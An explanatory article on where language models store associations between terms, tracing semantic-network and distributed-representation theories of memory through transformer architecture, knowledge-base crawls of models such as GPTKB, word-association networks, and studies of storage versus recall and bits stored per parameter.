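# How large language models store associations between terms, and where that knowledge resides

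## Semantic networks and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", it assigns "Seattle" a high probability. It does this using only billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, without having been given a table of buildings and cities. The weights are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use.

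An older way of putting facts into a computer is the semantic network, a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled links are relations between them. The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle takes two nodes and one link labelled "located in". Researchers write it as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The fact clearly resides in the link, since deleting the link removes the fact and leaves others, such as (Boeing, founded in, Seattle), unchanged. It is much harder to say whether anything in a language model corresponds to that link. Psychologists began a similar argument about human memory in the 1960s, which produced two views of stored knowledge that still frame the question.

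### Knowledge as a graph

Quillian (1966), in *Semantic Memory*, modelled human long-term memory as "a mass of nodes, interconnected by different kinds of associative links". Each meaning of a word has exactly one main node, which heads a small diagram of its definition. The diagram points to the main nodes of other words, so the definition of "food" points to "live", "meal" and "drink", which have their own definitions. The links need labels because plain associations leave out how two things are related. An unlabelled link between Boeing and Seattle, for example, would not record whether Boeing was founded there.

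On this account, a full concept is everything that a search can reach from the word's main node. The concept "machine" includes, far from its main node, the fact that a typewriter has a stop that keeps its carriage from flying off. Quillian wanted a memory that could answer questions nobody had anticipated when storing the information. He wrote a program that compared two words by tracing paths outward from both until they met at a common node, as the paths from "cry" and "comfort" do. The program then expressed the result in English. A trained adult built the network largely by hand, using a dictionary and common knowledge, so the program did not learn any of it.

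*Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*, a later report from Bolt Beranek and Newman, where Quillian worked, presented the design as both a practical way to store facts in a computer and a theory of human memory. As a theory, it needed a prediction, which came from inheritance. Many links in a semantic network are labeled "is a", as in "a canary is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". A property that all animals share, such as having skin, needs to be stored only once, at "animal", and canaries inherit it through these links. Similarly, if "mahi-mahi" is added below "fish", it inherits the general facts about fish without anyone having to store them again. Exceptions, such as the ostrich's inability to fly, are stored at the lower node and override inherited properties.

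If people store knowledge this way, moving up the chain should take time. Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins tested this in 1969. Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions* describes the experiment, in which people read short sentences and pressed one button for true and another for false. "A shark can bite" should be quick, since the property belongs to sharks in particular. "A shark can swim" requires a step up to "fish", and "A shark can eat" a further step to "animal". Each extra level added about 75 milliseconds, whether the sentence was about a property or category membership. The model doesn't predict response times for false sentences, because people can reject a sentence like "A shark plays basketball" for many reasons.

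The result became a textbook standard, but it did not hold up well. Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, review later work in which reaction times also depended on the tested property's typicality, frequency and correlation with other properties. Controlling for these factors can eliminate the advantage of the lower levels. Some results directly contradicted the tree structure. For example, people confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird, although the tree places "bird" between "chicken" and "animal".

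Experimenters can't control people's past experience with familiar words, so Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, taught people invented material instead. Their first three experiments used coloured shapes with nested properties, families of artificial bugs, and an explicit tree of new categories. None produced the predicted pattern. Reaction times followed distance in the hierarchy only in a fourth experiment, where people learned the hierarchy as pairs of new category names. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason along it, but that doing so is "difficult and avoided whenever possible". The 75 milliseconds per level are therefore weak evidence for a stored tree.

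Collins and Elizabeth Loftus had already relaxed the model's strict hierarchy in 1975. They let any node connect to any other and gave the links between a concept and its categories different strengths. *Conceptual Hierarchies in a Flat Attractor Network* (O'Connor, Cree and McRae, 2009) explains one reason for the change. In a strict tree each concept has one parent, but a knife can be a weapon, a tool or a utensil. The tree also could not represent typicality, such as people judging a carrot a better example of a vegetable than a pumpkin. Dropping the strict hierarchy was a return to Quillian's 1966 version, which had "no predetermined hierarchy of superclasses and subclasses".

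Retrieval in the revised model works by spreading activation. Reading a word activates its node, the activation flows along the links to neighbouring nodes, and a search ends where activation from two starting points meets. The same mechanism accounts for priming. In the typical figures that Baylor University gives, people take about 600 milliseconds to recognise "nurse" as a word and about 550 if they have just seen "doctor". (In work on language models, "activation" has a different meaning: any number or vector that the model computes while it processes a particular text, as opposed to a stored weight.)

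O'Connor and colleagues point out that neither version of the graph theory includes a mechanism that determines which nodes are linked and how strongly, a weakness that bears directly on language models. A theorist who can draw links freely can fit almost any data. The rival account instead started from learning.

### Concepts as patterns of activity

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of their connections and computes a new number from the results. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) wrote in *Distributed Representations* that the most straightforward way to represent things in such a network is to use one unit per entity, which they called a local representation. A semantic network implemented in hardware would be local in this sense, with one unit for Seattle and another for the Space Needle. In a distributed representation,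 a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

According to Rogers and McClelland, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1981 that a network of this second kind could reproduce inheritance without following links, but he had to design the patterns by hand. By 1986 the field had backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used backpropagation to let the network learn the patterns itself.

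The task used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. *Family trees / kinship task*, a recent reproduction by cybertronai, lists twelve relations, such as father, aunt and nephew. The network received a person and a relation and had to output the person who completes the triple. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. But the signal from the 24 person units had to pass through a layer of only six, which led the network to develop units whose activity tracked nationality, generation and branch of the family. With these features, the network no longer needs a separate entry for each person's father, because a few weights can encode the pattern that the answer is one generation older and of the same nationality.

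David Rumelhart simplified Hinton's design around 1990 and applied it to the facts in Collins and Quillian's tree. One group of input units stands for items such as canary and robin, and another for four relations (has, can, is, ISA). Signals pass through hidden layers to output units for attributes and names. After training, "canary" together with "has" yields wings and feathers, and "canary" together with "ISA" yields both bird and canary. Canary has its own input unit, but the network stores what it has learned about canaries in the hidden pattern that this unit produces. Murphy and colleagues observe that the system contains no concept node for canary that links to its features or to "bird".

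The network also has no link for "a canary can fly". The weights that produce this output also produce "a robin can fly", because canary and robin have similar hidden patterns and similar patterns give similar outputs. Inheritance here is a by-product of similarity. If a new item's pattern resembles those of known birds, the network immediately attributes wings to it, using weights learned from other birds.

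Damage also affects such a network differently from a graph. When Rogers and McClelland added noise to the weights of one, it could still output "bird" for a canary after it had stopped producing "canary". Patients with semantic dementia, a disease that progressively destroys knowledge of meanings, lose knowledge in the same order. They can still confirm that a canary has skin when they can no longer reliably say whether it sings. This does not decide between the two models, because the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington had earlier explained the order of loss in graph terms, by supposing that retrieval activates the top of the tree first.

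O'Connor and colleagues' own network provides a stronger argument. They trained it on 541 everyday concepts and 20 broader categories, with 2,349 features in a single layer, and removed from the data every feature that named a category, such as "a vegetable". The design had no hierarchy, yet the network reproduced people's typicality ratings and predicted how quickly they verify features of the broader categories. Tree-like behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a tree-like internal structure.

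Adding a link to a graph leaves the rest of the graph unchanged, but a neural network stores many items in the same weights, so learning a new item can damage what it already knows. Rogers and McClelland recall simulations with Rumelhart's network in which forcing in a new item quickly did this. Slow training that mixed new items with old ones avoided the damage. Changing one fact in a language model raises the same difficulty.

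### The parts of a transformer

The networks of Hinton and Rumelhart received facts as triples, with a dedicated input unit for each relation, whereas a language model receives sentences. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its parts determine what researchers can look for when they search for a stored fact.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Space Needle" takes up at least two of them, so the tower has no input unit of its own. A table, the embedding table, then supplies a vector for each token, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the model. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Leaving aside some rescaling, it performs two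 additions at every position:

x ← x + attention(x, together with the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + feed-forward(x)

Attention moves information between positions using four matrices, each of size *d* × *d*. The first turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the second turns the vectors at this and all earlier positions into keys. The better a key matches the query, the more that position contributes. The third matrix determines what each position passes on, and the fourth writes the weighted sum of these outputs into the residual stream. In practice, the model splits this computation among many parallel heads, which can attend to different positions.

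The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, treats each position separately:

feed-forward(x) = W_out · f(W_in · x)

In the standard design, the matrix W_in has 4*d* rows. Each row belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron, whose input is the dot product of that row with x, a measure of how well the two match. The function f lets large positive values through and suppresses most negative ones. Each active unit then adds its own column of W_out to the residual stream, in proportion to its activity. Some researchers read these layers as key-value memories because each row detects a pattern and the corresponding column supplies an output, much like an entry in a lookup table.

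After the last layer, the model scores the vector at the final position against a vector for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In the example, the final position is "of". Its vector began as the embedding of a preposition and contained nothing about towers, so anything that favours "Seattle" over "London" must have come from earlier positions through attention. The vector at "Needle" cannot depend on the later words "is in the city of", so the layers add the same information there whether the question is about the city, the height or the year of construction.

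During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous amount of text. It assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the error is −log *p*, and backpropagation adjusts the weights so that *p* would have been slightly larger. A sentence about the Space Needle can therefore change weights in every layer by a tiny amount, but the procedure never chooses an address and writes a triple there.

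Counting the weights shows where there is room for knowledge. In each layer of a model with width *d*, attention has four matrices of *d*² weights each, and the feed-forward part has two matrices of 4*d*² each. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so *d*² is about 151 million.

| Part | Weights per layer | GPT-3, one layer | GPT-3, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4*d*² | 0.60 billion | 58 billion |
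| Feed-forward | 8*d*² | 1.21 billion | 116 billion |
| Both | 12*d*² | 1.81 billion | 174 billion |

The embedding table, for a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, adds about 0.6 billion weights, which brings the total very close to the 175 billion that OpenAI reports for the model. Two thirds of the weights are in the feed-forward layers. That makes them the obvious place to look for a large store of facts, though their capacity doesn't show that the facts are stored there.

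Newer models depart from these proportions. Many have fewer attention weights because several heads share keys and values, and many use a feed-forward part with three matrices and fewer hidden units. The largest change is the mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with many alternatives, called "experts", and adds a small router that selects a few of them for each token. With 64 experts of 8*d*² weights each, a layer would store 512*d*² feed-forward weights, but if the router selects two experts, only 16*d*² of them process any one token. Anyone stating how much such a model stores per parameter has to specify whether they are counting all the parameters or only those used for each token.

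### Three meanings of "where"

In a semantic network, a single link stores a fact, serves as the path for retrieving it, and expresses its content through the link's label and endpoints. No single object in a transformer does all three, so asking where a fact resides means asking where it is stored, what path retrieval takes, and what expresses its content. These questions may have different answers.

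One question is which weights store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Weights exist whether or not the model is processing text, and an answer would name matrices, or particular rows and columns. The natural test is to change or switch off those weights and check whether the model stops placing the Space Needle in Seattle but still places other towers in the same cities as before.

The question of when the fact becomes available, by layer and token position, is about activations during a single run. For example, the vector at "Needle" might contain what the model needs to produce "Seattle" by layer 20, while the vector at "of" might not contain it until layer 40. Researchers test such claims by copying an activation from one run into another and checking how the output changes.

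A property such as being in Seattle may correspond to a direction v in the model's *d*-dimensional activation space, so that the dot product v · x with a residual-stream vector x is large when the property applies and small when it does not. Units need not line up with such directions, and the directions may overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions. A simple classifier, or probe, that learns to read the property from the activations can find a candidate for v, but its success does not prove that later layers use the same direction.

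Suppose that feed-forward weights in layer 15 add the Seattle direction at "Needle", and that attention in layer 40 copies it to "of". A researcher who looks only at the final position will see the Seattle direction appear in layer 40 and may conclude that the knowledge is stored there. But the attention weights in that layer might copy the city for any landmark and store nothing about the Space Needle. Erasing them would still stop the model from answering correctly. The association could also be spread across a dozen layers, with weights in each adding a small part of the Seattle direction, as many weights in Rumelhart's network together produce "a canary can fly". In that case, the question of which weights store the association would have no short answer, even if the questions about position and direction did.

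## What questioning a model reveals

Anyone can ask a language model where the Space Needle is without access to its weights. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) credits Fabio Petroni and colleagues with first proposing, in 2019, that a language model could serve as a knowledge base, meaning a large database of triples. Petroni's group rewrote known triples as fill-in-the-blank sentences, like "The Space Needle is located in ___", and checked whether the model supplied the right word. It often did, which made the model a rough knowledge base. But the answers also depended on the wording, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model lacked the fact or only that the sentence was a poor cue.

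Another drawback of a fixed list of questions is that it can only reveal facts that somebody thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this problem availability bias in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They instead use the model's answers to determine the next question.

### Crawling a model for triples

The GPTKB project works much like a web crawler. It starts from one seed entity, Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who wrote in 1945 about organising knowledge through links. The model is prompted to list all the facts it can about Bush as triples, including at least one that states what type of thing he is. A second prompt has the same model pick out the named entities among the objects of these triples, such as MIT and Bush's birthplace, and leave out dates and descriptive phrases. Each new entity joins a queue, and the model is later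 prompted for triples about it, which supply more entities. The crawl reaches Kyoto three steps from Bush. The choice of seed hardly matters, since almost any entity leads quickly to a famous place or institution that connects to the rest.

The first run used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Hu and colleagues stopped it ten steps from the seed. They had asked about 5.8 million names and received triples for 2.9 million of them. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and five or ten for obscure ones, and the length of the answers partly reflects this instruction. The model returned ten triples for about 860,000 entities and fifty for 66,000, and most of the other counts were close to one of these values.

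In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the crawl on the larger GPT-4.1. Both runs identified entities by name alone, so "Elbe", "River Elbe" and "The Elbe River" became separate entities, with slightly different lengths for the river. Conversely, the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's film *Munich* would share an entry.

Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, dealt with this by giving every entity an identifier and a short description. When GPT-5.1 produces a triple such as (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), the program retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names, and a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, compares their descriptions with the triple. GPT-5-mini can choose one of them, mark the object as new, or abstain. A new object gets its own description, in this case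 of a film, and is then compared with entities that have exactly the same name. Later requests for facts include the description, so the answers concern the film and not the city.

GPTKB 2.0 reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities and kept apart about 132,000 entities that shared a name with another. A version that relied on names alone listed 365 entities as eurozone members. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, while the eurozone actually has 21 member countries.

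| Run | Model that supplied the facts | Entities | Triples | Cost | Triples judged true (automatic check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | $3,500 | 31% |
| GPTKB v1.5, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | $14,136 | 75.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 92.8% |

The runs were checked differently, so the threefold difference in the last column may not reflect a gain in accuracy. For the first run, a program searched the web for the subject and object of each of 1,000 sampled triples, and another language model decided whether the top five snippets supported the triple. It judged 31% true, 7% false and 61% "plausible", meaning that the snippets fitted the triple without stating it. Search snippets rarely mention somebody's hobbies, so a low share of confirmed triples was likely even if the triples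 were accurate.

The automatic check of the GPT-4.1 run classed only 5% of triples as plausible and 19.5% as false. People who judged 100 triples by hand found 75% true and 14% false. GPT-4.1 is the stronger model, so it probably did not produce more falsehoods than GPT-4o-mini. More likely, the two checks sorted doubtful cases differently.

For GPTKB 2.0, people judged 94.5% of 200 triples true, close to the automatic result for 1,000. Here the judges saw a description of each triple's subject as well as the triple itself. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) withheld the descriptions from the automatic judge, the share it judged true fell from 92.8% to 80%. Without a description, a statement about the director of the film *Munich* looks wrong to a judge who is thinking of the city. The fairest figure to compare with GPT-4.1's 75.5% is therefore probably 80%, a much smaller improvement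 than the table suggests.

But models differ in accuracy. Hu and colleagues crawled about 20,000 entities with each of three models and applied the same check. They confirmed 38% of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o.

If Ann is married to Bob, Bob is married to Ann, and a semantic network can record both facts with one link. Yet of 318,000 marriage triples from GPT-4o-mini, only 8,000 had a counterpart in the other direction, and most of GPT-4.1's lacked one too. The model may store the association in one direction only, but the counterpart could also be missing because the answer about Bob listed ten other facts, or because the crawl never asked about him.

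### What a second crawl finds

If a crawl captured everything a model stores, it would end on its own, and a second crawl would find the same things. The first two large crawls tested neither condition, because they stopped at a fixed depth and ran only once. To make the problem small enough to study, Giordano and Razniewski restricted the prompts to a single topic (ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, or the German stock index DAX 40). They ran each topic ten times on GPT-4.1-mini with the randomness setting at zero.

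All 30 crawls ended on their own. A Babylon crawl took about three hours and found around 1,670 entities, with a typical variation of 12% between runs. Changing the seed from Hammurabi to an obscure deity, or raising the randomness setting, made little difference to these results.

Changing the language or the model mattered much more. Crawls in Italian, German and French were still running after 96 hours and had produced ever longer variants of the same names. Among five other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished in about an hour, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B did not finish. Llama 4 Scout invented database identifiers and treated them as entities, and Teuken kept adding "-mu" to a Babylonian king's name. Even the models that finished may not do so reliably. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes tests of a newer crawling tool in which gpt-oss-120b's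 crawl on Babylon was still running when it reached a six-hour limit.

The size of a crawl was much more stable than its contents. Of all the entities that appeared in either of two Babylon runs, on average a third appeared in both under exactly the same name. When close variants also counted as matches, 58% of the entities in one run had a match in the other. The overlap was greater for well-known entities than for obscure ones.

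Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the knowledge is consistent but variably expressed, but their comparison of two runs suggests that wording is only part of the explanation. Of the 1,060 entities in one run that had no exact counterpart in the other, only 152 had a near-identical name there. The strict similarity threshold would have missed some synonyms, but many entities were absent. A crawl can reach an entity only through another entity's triples, so when an answer leaves out a link, the crawl also loses everything that depended on that link. One run produced 14 triples about Hammurabi, and another produced 40, including all of the 14.

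The facts missing from the shorter answer were still in the weights, which were the same in both runs. A crawl therefore gives a lower bound on what a model stores, because each answer is a sample and a better prompt or another attempt would bring up more. The number of facts also depends on the language of the prompt. Giordano and colleagues' sample crawl about San Francisco on Google's Gemma 4 26B yielded 63,900 facts in Spanish but 51,200 in English.

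Some of the triples were never stored, however, so their raw number can't serve as the lower bound. GPT-4o-mini, for example, invented series of characters such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". Even a true triple can be a good guess. A model that has stored Lyon as somebody's birthplace can answer that the person is French without storing that separately, just as Rumelhart's network inferred that a new bird had wings.

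Hu and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o-mini stores at least one triple for every 79 parameters. They divided an outside estimate of the model's size, about 8 billion parameters, by their 101 million triples. However, those triples include guesses and duplicates as well as facts, and OpenAI has not published the model's size.

### Networks of free associations

Triples leave out looser associations, such as the one between "doctor" and "hospital". Psychologists study these by giving people a cue word and asking for the first words that come to mind. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to three models: Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku. They used about 12,000 cues from a large human study, asked for three responses to each, and repeated every prompt 100 times.

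To build a network, they linked each cue to its responses and weighted each link by frequency. If "cat" came up 20 times in response to "dog", the link from "dog" to "cat" had a weight of 20. They then ignored the direction of the links, removed words not in a standard lexical database, and dropped any response that occurred only once for its cue.

The networks were similar in density but differed in most of their links. On average, a word had 26 neighbours in the human network, 20 in Mistral's and 28 in Llama 3's. Among the words each model's network shared with the human one, Mistral's lacked 69% of the human links, Llama 3's lacked 70% and Haiku's lacked 84%. Haiku gave about 15,000 different responses in total, while people gave about 117,000. Part of this contrast comes from the study's design, because the human answers came from many people with different lives, while each model's answers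 came from repeated runs of one set of weights.

According to *Semantic network analysis of abstract and concrete word associations* (2021), Steyvers and Tenenbaum found in 2005 that human association networks are "small worlds", in which most words have few links but a short chain connects almost any two. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 81 psychology students to see whether a model's network has a similar shape. The students named animals, named fruit and vegetables, and gave associations to "building" and "notebook", and GPT-4o did the same tasks in 81 separate chats. The researchers linked two words when the same participants tended to give both. They also used a separate test to split the students into a more creative half and a less creative half.

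| Measure | GPT-4o | Less creative students | More creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length (links on the shortest route between two words) | 4.38 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Clustering (how often a word's neighbours are neighbours of each other) | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Modularity (how cleanly the network splits into groups) | 0.692 | 0.666 | 0.662 |

GPT-4o's network was more spread out and more divided into separate groups. Its clustering was also lower, by a tiny but statistically significant amount. Domanti and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found the same three differences by comparing 30 people with models that played people in 30 occupations.

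These networks depend on differences between participants. Two students may list different animals because one grew up on a farm, but two chats with GPT-4o differ only through random sampling. The longer paths may therefore reflect how its answers vary from chat to chat more than how it organises animals, so they don't necessarily show that concepts lie further apart inside the model.

Abramski and colleagues also tested their networks by simulating spreading activation. They took 50 target words, each with a related and an unrelated prime, such as "thunder" and "hurt" for "lightning". The prime starts with all the activation. At each step, every word keeps part of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links. They then measured how much activation had reached the target and compared this with how quickly people had recognised the target after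 seeing the same prime.

In every network, related primes sent more activation to the target than unrelated ones, and people responded faster when the activation was higher. The correlation between activation and response time was −0.63 for the human network, −0.62 for Mistral, −0.61 for Llama 3 and −0.66 for Haiku. Haiku's network did at least as well as the human one even though it lacked 84% of the human network's links. Evidently, many different networks can pass this test if they place "thunder" closer to "lightning" than "hurt" is, so we can infer little from a pass about the structure that produced the associations.

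In the same simulation, the networks differed more clearly when the primes were words such as "woman" and "man" and the targets were stereotyped adjectives. For adjectives associated with women, such as "gentle", the effect of the prime's gender was 0.69 in the human network but 0.15 in Llama 3's. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) extended the comparison to religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party. They found that the models' biases matched human ones in some respects and differed in others.

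Models may also separate different kinds of relation less clearly than people do. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) built three networks each for humans, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: one from free associations, one from definitions and one from category relations such as "a doctor is a medical professional". The three networks were structurally distinct only for humans, and the researchers suggest that the models lack some human-like knowledge of categories. However, the comparison is uneven because the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, an expert-compiled database, while the models produced theirs on demand.

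None of these graphs shows where a model stores an association. A link with a weight of 20 means that a word appeared in 20 answers, and it doesn't correspond to any particular parameter in the model. Networks of the kind Hinton and Rumelhart trained have no links between concepts, but questioning one and drawing lines between its answers would also produce a graph.

### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

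Questioning a model can show whether it answered wrongly because it hadn't stored the fact or because it had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for both problems, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They collected eight answers to each prompt.

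The researchers used two prompts to test whether a model had stored a fact. One gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the word before the answer and let it continue, and the other ended the passage with a direct question. The passage, typically about 100 words long, recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. The researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either prompt were right.

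The test for knowing the fact was stricter. Without the passage, the model had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half of the time. Two were differently worded questions about where Oasis first played, and two were about which band first played at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues also checked whether a model passed only when it could write out intermediate text ("thinking") before answering.

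GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and even with thinking, 11 to 12%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

The gap between storage and recall comes partly from how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model got each question right for 90% of facts, and its errors were independent, only 66% of facts would count as known. Errors on the same fact are surely related, so the real effect is smaller. Developers also favour Wikipedia as training data, so the 95% figure can't be generalised to all facts.

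Comparisons within a single test use the same definitions throughout, and they support the same conclusion. For Gemini 3 Pro, rarity reduced recall much more than storage. The model had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones.

The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the association in both directions and have trouble only with retrieving it in reverse. But if the options include Oasis, a model can also start from the band and check whether its first gig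 was at the Boardwalk, which requires only the forward association. So the multiple-choice result, like the one-sided marriages in GPTKB, doesn't establish whether the weights hold a reverse link.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking does not work mainly by clever guessing, although guesses also benefit from related facts that the model has stored.

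Repeated sampling gives similar evidence. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can encode a fact and still fail to produce it in a very large number of attempts, which they called hidden knowledge. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions from three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the models answered more questions correctly at least once, in some cases nearly twice as many. Most of the questions were about a single fact, so they needed little step-by-step reasoning.

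Part of the benefit of reasoning came from computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less. Very long filler made results worse, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

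The content of the model's reasoning accounts for much of the rest of the improvement. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model wrote while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and supplied the others as context with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly on its own but correctly when given a list of the first nine. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

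The researchers compare this to spreading activation, but the mechanism may differ, because the names of the nine kings become part of the text and attention can draw on them directly. Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On one set of questions, 71% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, but only 32% were correct when at least one was false. Hard questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

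Reasoning models do not necessarily reason well about what they know by default. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four of them on two sets of trivia questions and found that they recalled more when the prompt explicitly told them to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also improved their recall. How many facts questioning can bring out therefore depends on both how many the model's weights hold and how the model has learned to retrieve them.

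## How many facts fit per parameter

A crawl of a model's knowledge produces a count of triples, but some triples contain more information than others. An exact date of birth contains much more than the fact that somebody is French, and a model can guess some triples without having stored them. To find out how much a set of weights can hold, researchers therefore often train models on random data, which no model could guess, and measure in bits what the models have learned.

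### Counting in bits

Suppose a company has its head office in one of 1,024 equally likely cities. Finding the city takes ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the list, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The fact therefore contains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information.

A model can store part of a fact. If it assigns probability *p* to the right city, it still lacks −log₂ *p* bits, and it has stored the rest:

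stored bits = 10 + log₂ *p*

A model that is certain of the right city has stored all ten bits. If it divides its probability equally between the right city and one other, it has stored nine. If it has learned only that the office is in a country with 32 of the cities, it has stored five, and if it gives all 1,024 the same probability, it has stored none. Training reduces the number of missing bits, −log *p*, so researchers can calculate the stored bits from the probabilities a model gives to the words stating the facts.

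The number of bits per parameter is the total number of stored bits divided by the number of parameters. A model with 100 million parameters that has stored 220 million bits has a ratio of 2.2. The ratio cannot exceed the number of bits the computer uses to hold each parameter, usually 16 or 32 during training.

### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this measure to short biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. A program chose these at random from 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, and also chose one of two pronouns. The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds nothing. One person's attributes therefore contain

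log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

Learning which million of the 160 million possible names exist adds about 7 bits per person to this, bringing the total for a million people to roughly 55 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. When the models saw each fact 1,000 times, usually in varied wording, the best ones stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for both deep, narrow models and shallow, wide ones. When the biographies required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned them almost perfectly. With only 100 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

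The researchers then varied the conditions. Where they reported a change as a factor, the table converts it to an approximate ratio.

| Exposures to each fact | Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Standard model | 2 |
| 1,000 | Weights rounded to 8 bits after training | 2 |
| 1,000 | Weights rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 32 experts per layer, counting all of them | 1.5 |
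| 100 | Standard model | 1 |
| 100 | Seven eighths of the training text is useless | 0.05 |
| 100 | The same, with a marker before each useful text | 0.5 |

The mixture-of-experts model used under 9% of its parameters for any one token but lost only about a quarter of its capacity. The experts not used for a given token still held facts about other people, so the total number of parameters is a better measure of how much such a model can store than the number used per token.

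The useless text consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared in training once or never. The model saw these biographies too rarely to learn them, yet they cut its capacity for the useful facts about twentyfold. Useless text that repeated the same thousand people did not reduce capacity. Adding a marker to the start of each useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss to about twofold, which suggests that the model learned to use the marker to identify text worth memorising. A web address at the top of each page might have the same effect in ordinary training data.

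Two thirds of a standard transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers, but attention weights can evidently store facts when those layers are removed. After 1,000 exposures, models without feed-forward layers also reached about 2 bits per remaining parameter, though they held fewer facts in total because they were smaller. This doesn't show that attention stores many facts in a model that has both parts. After 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers lowered the number of bits per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, so these layers at least make learning faster.

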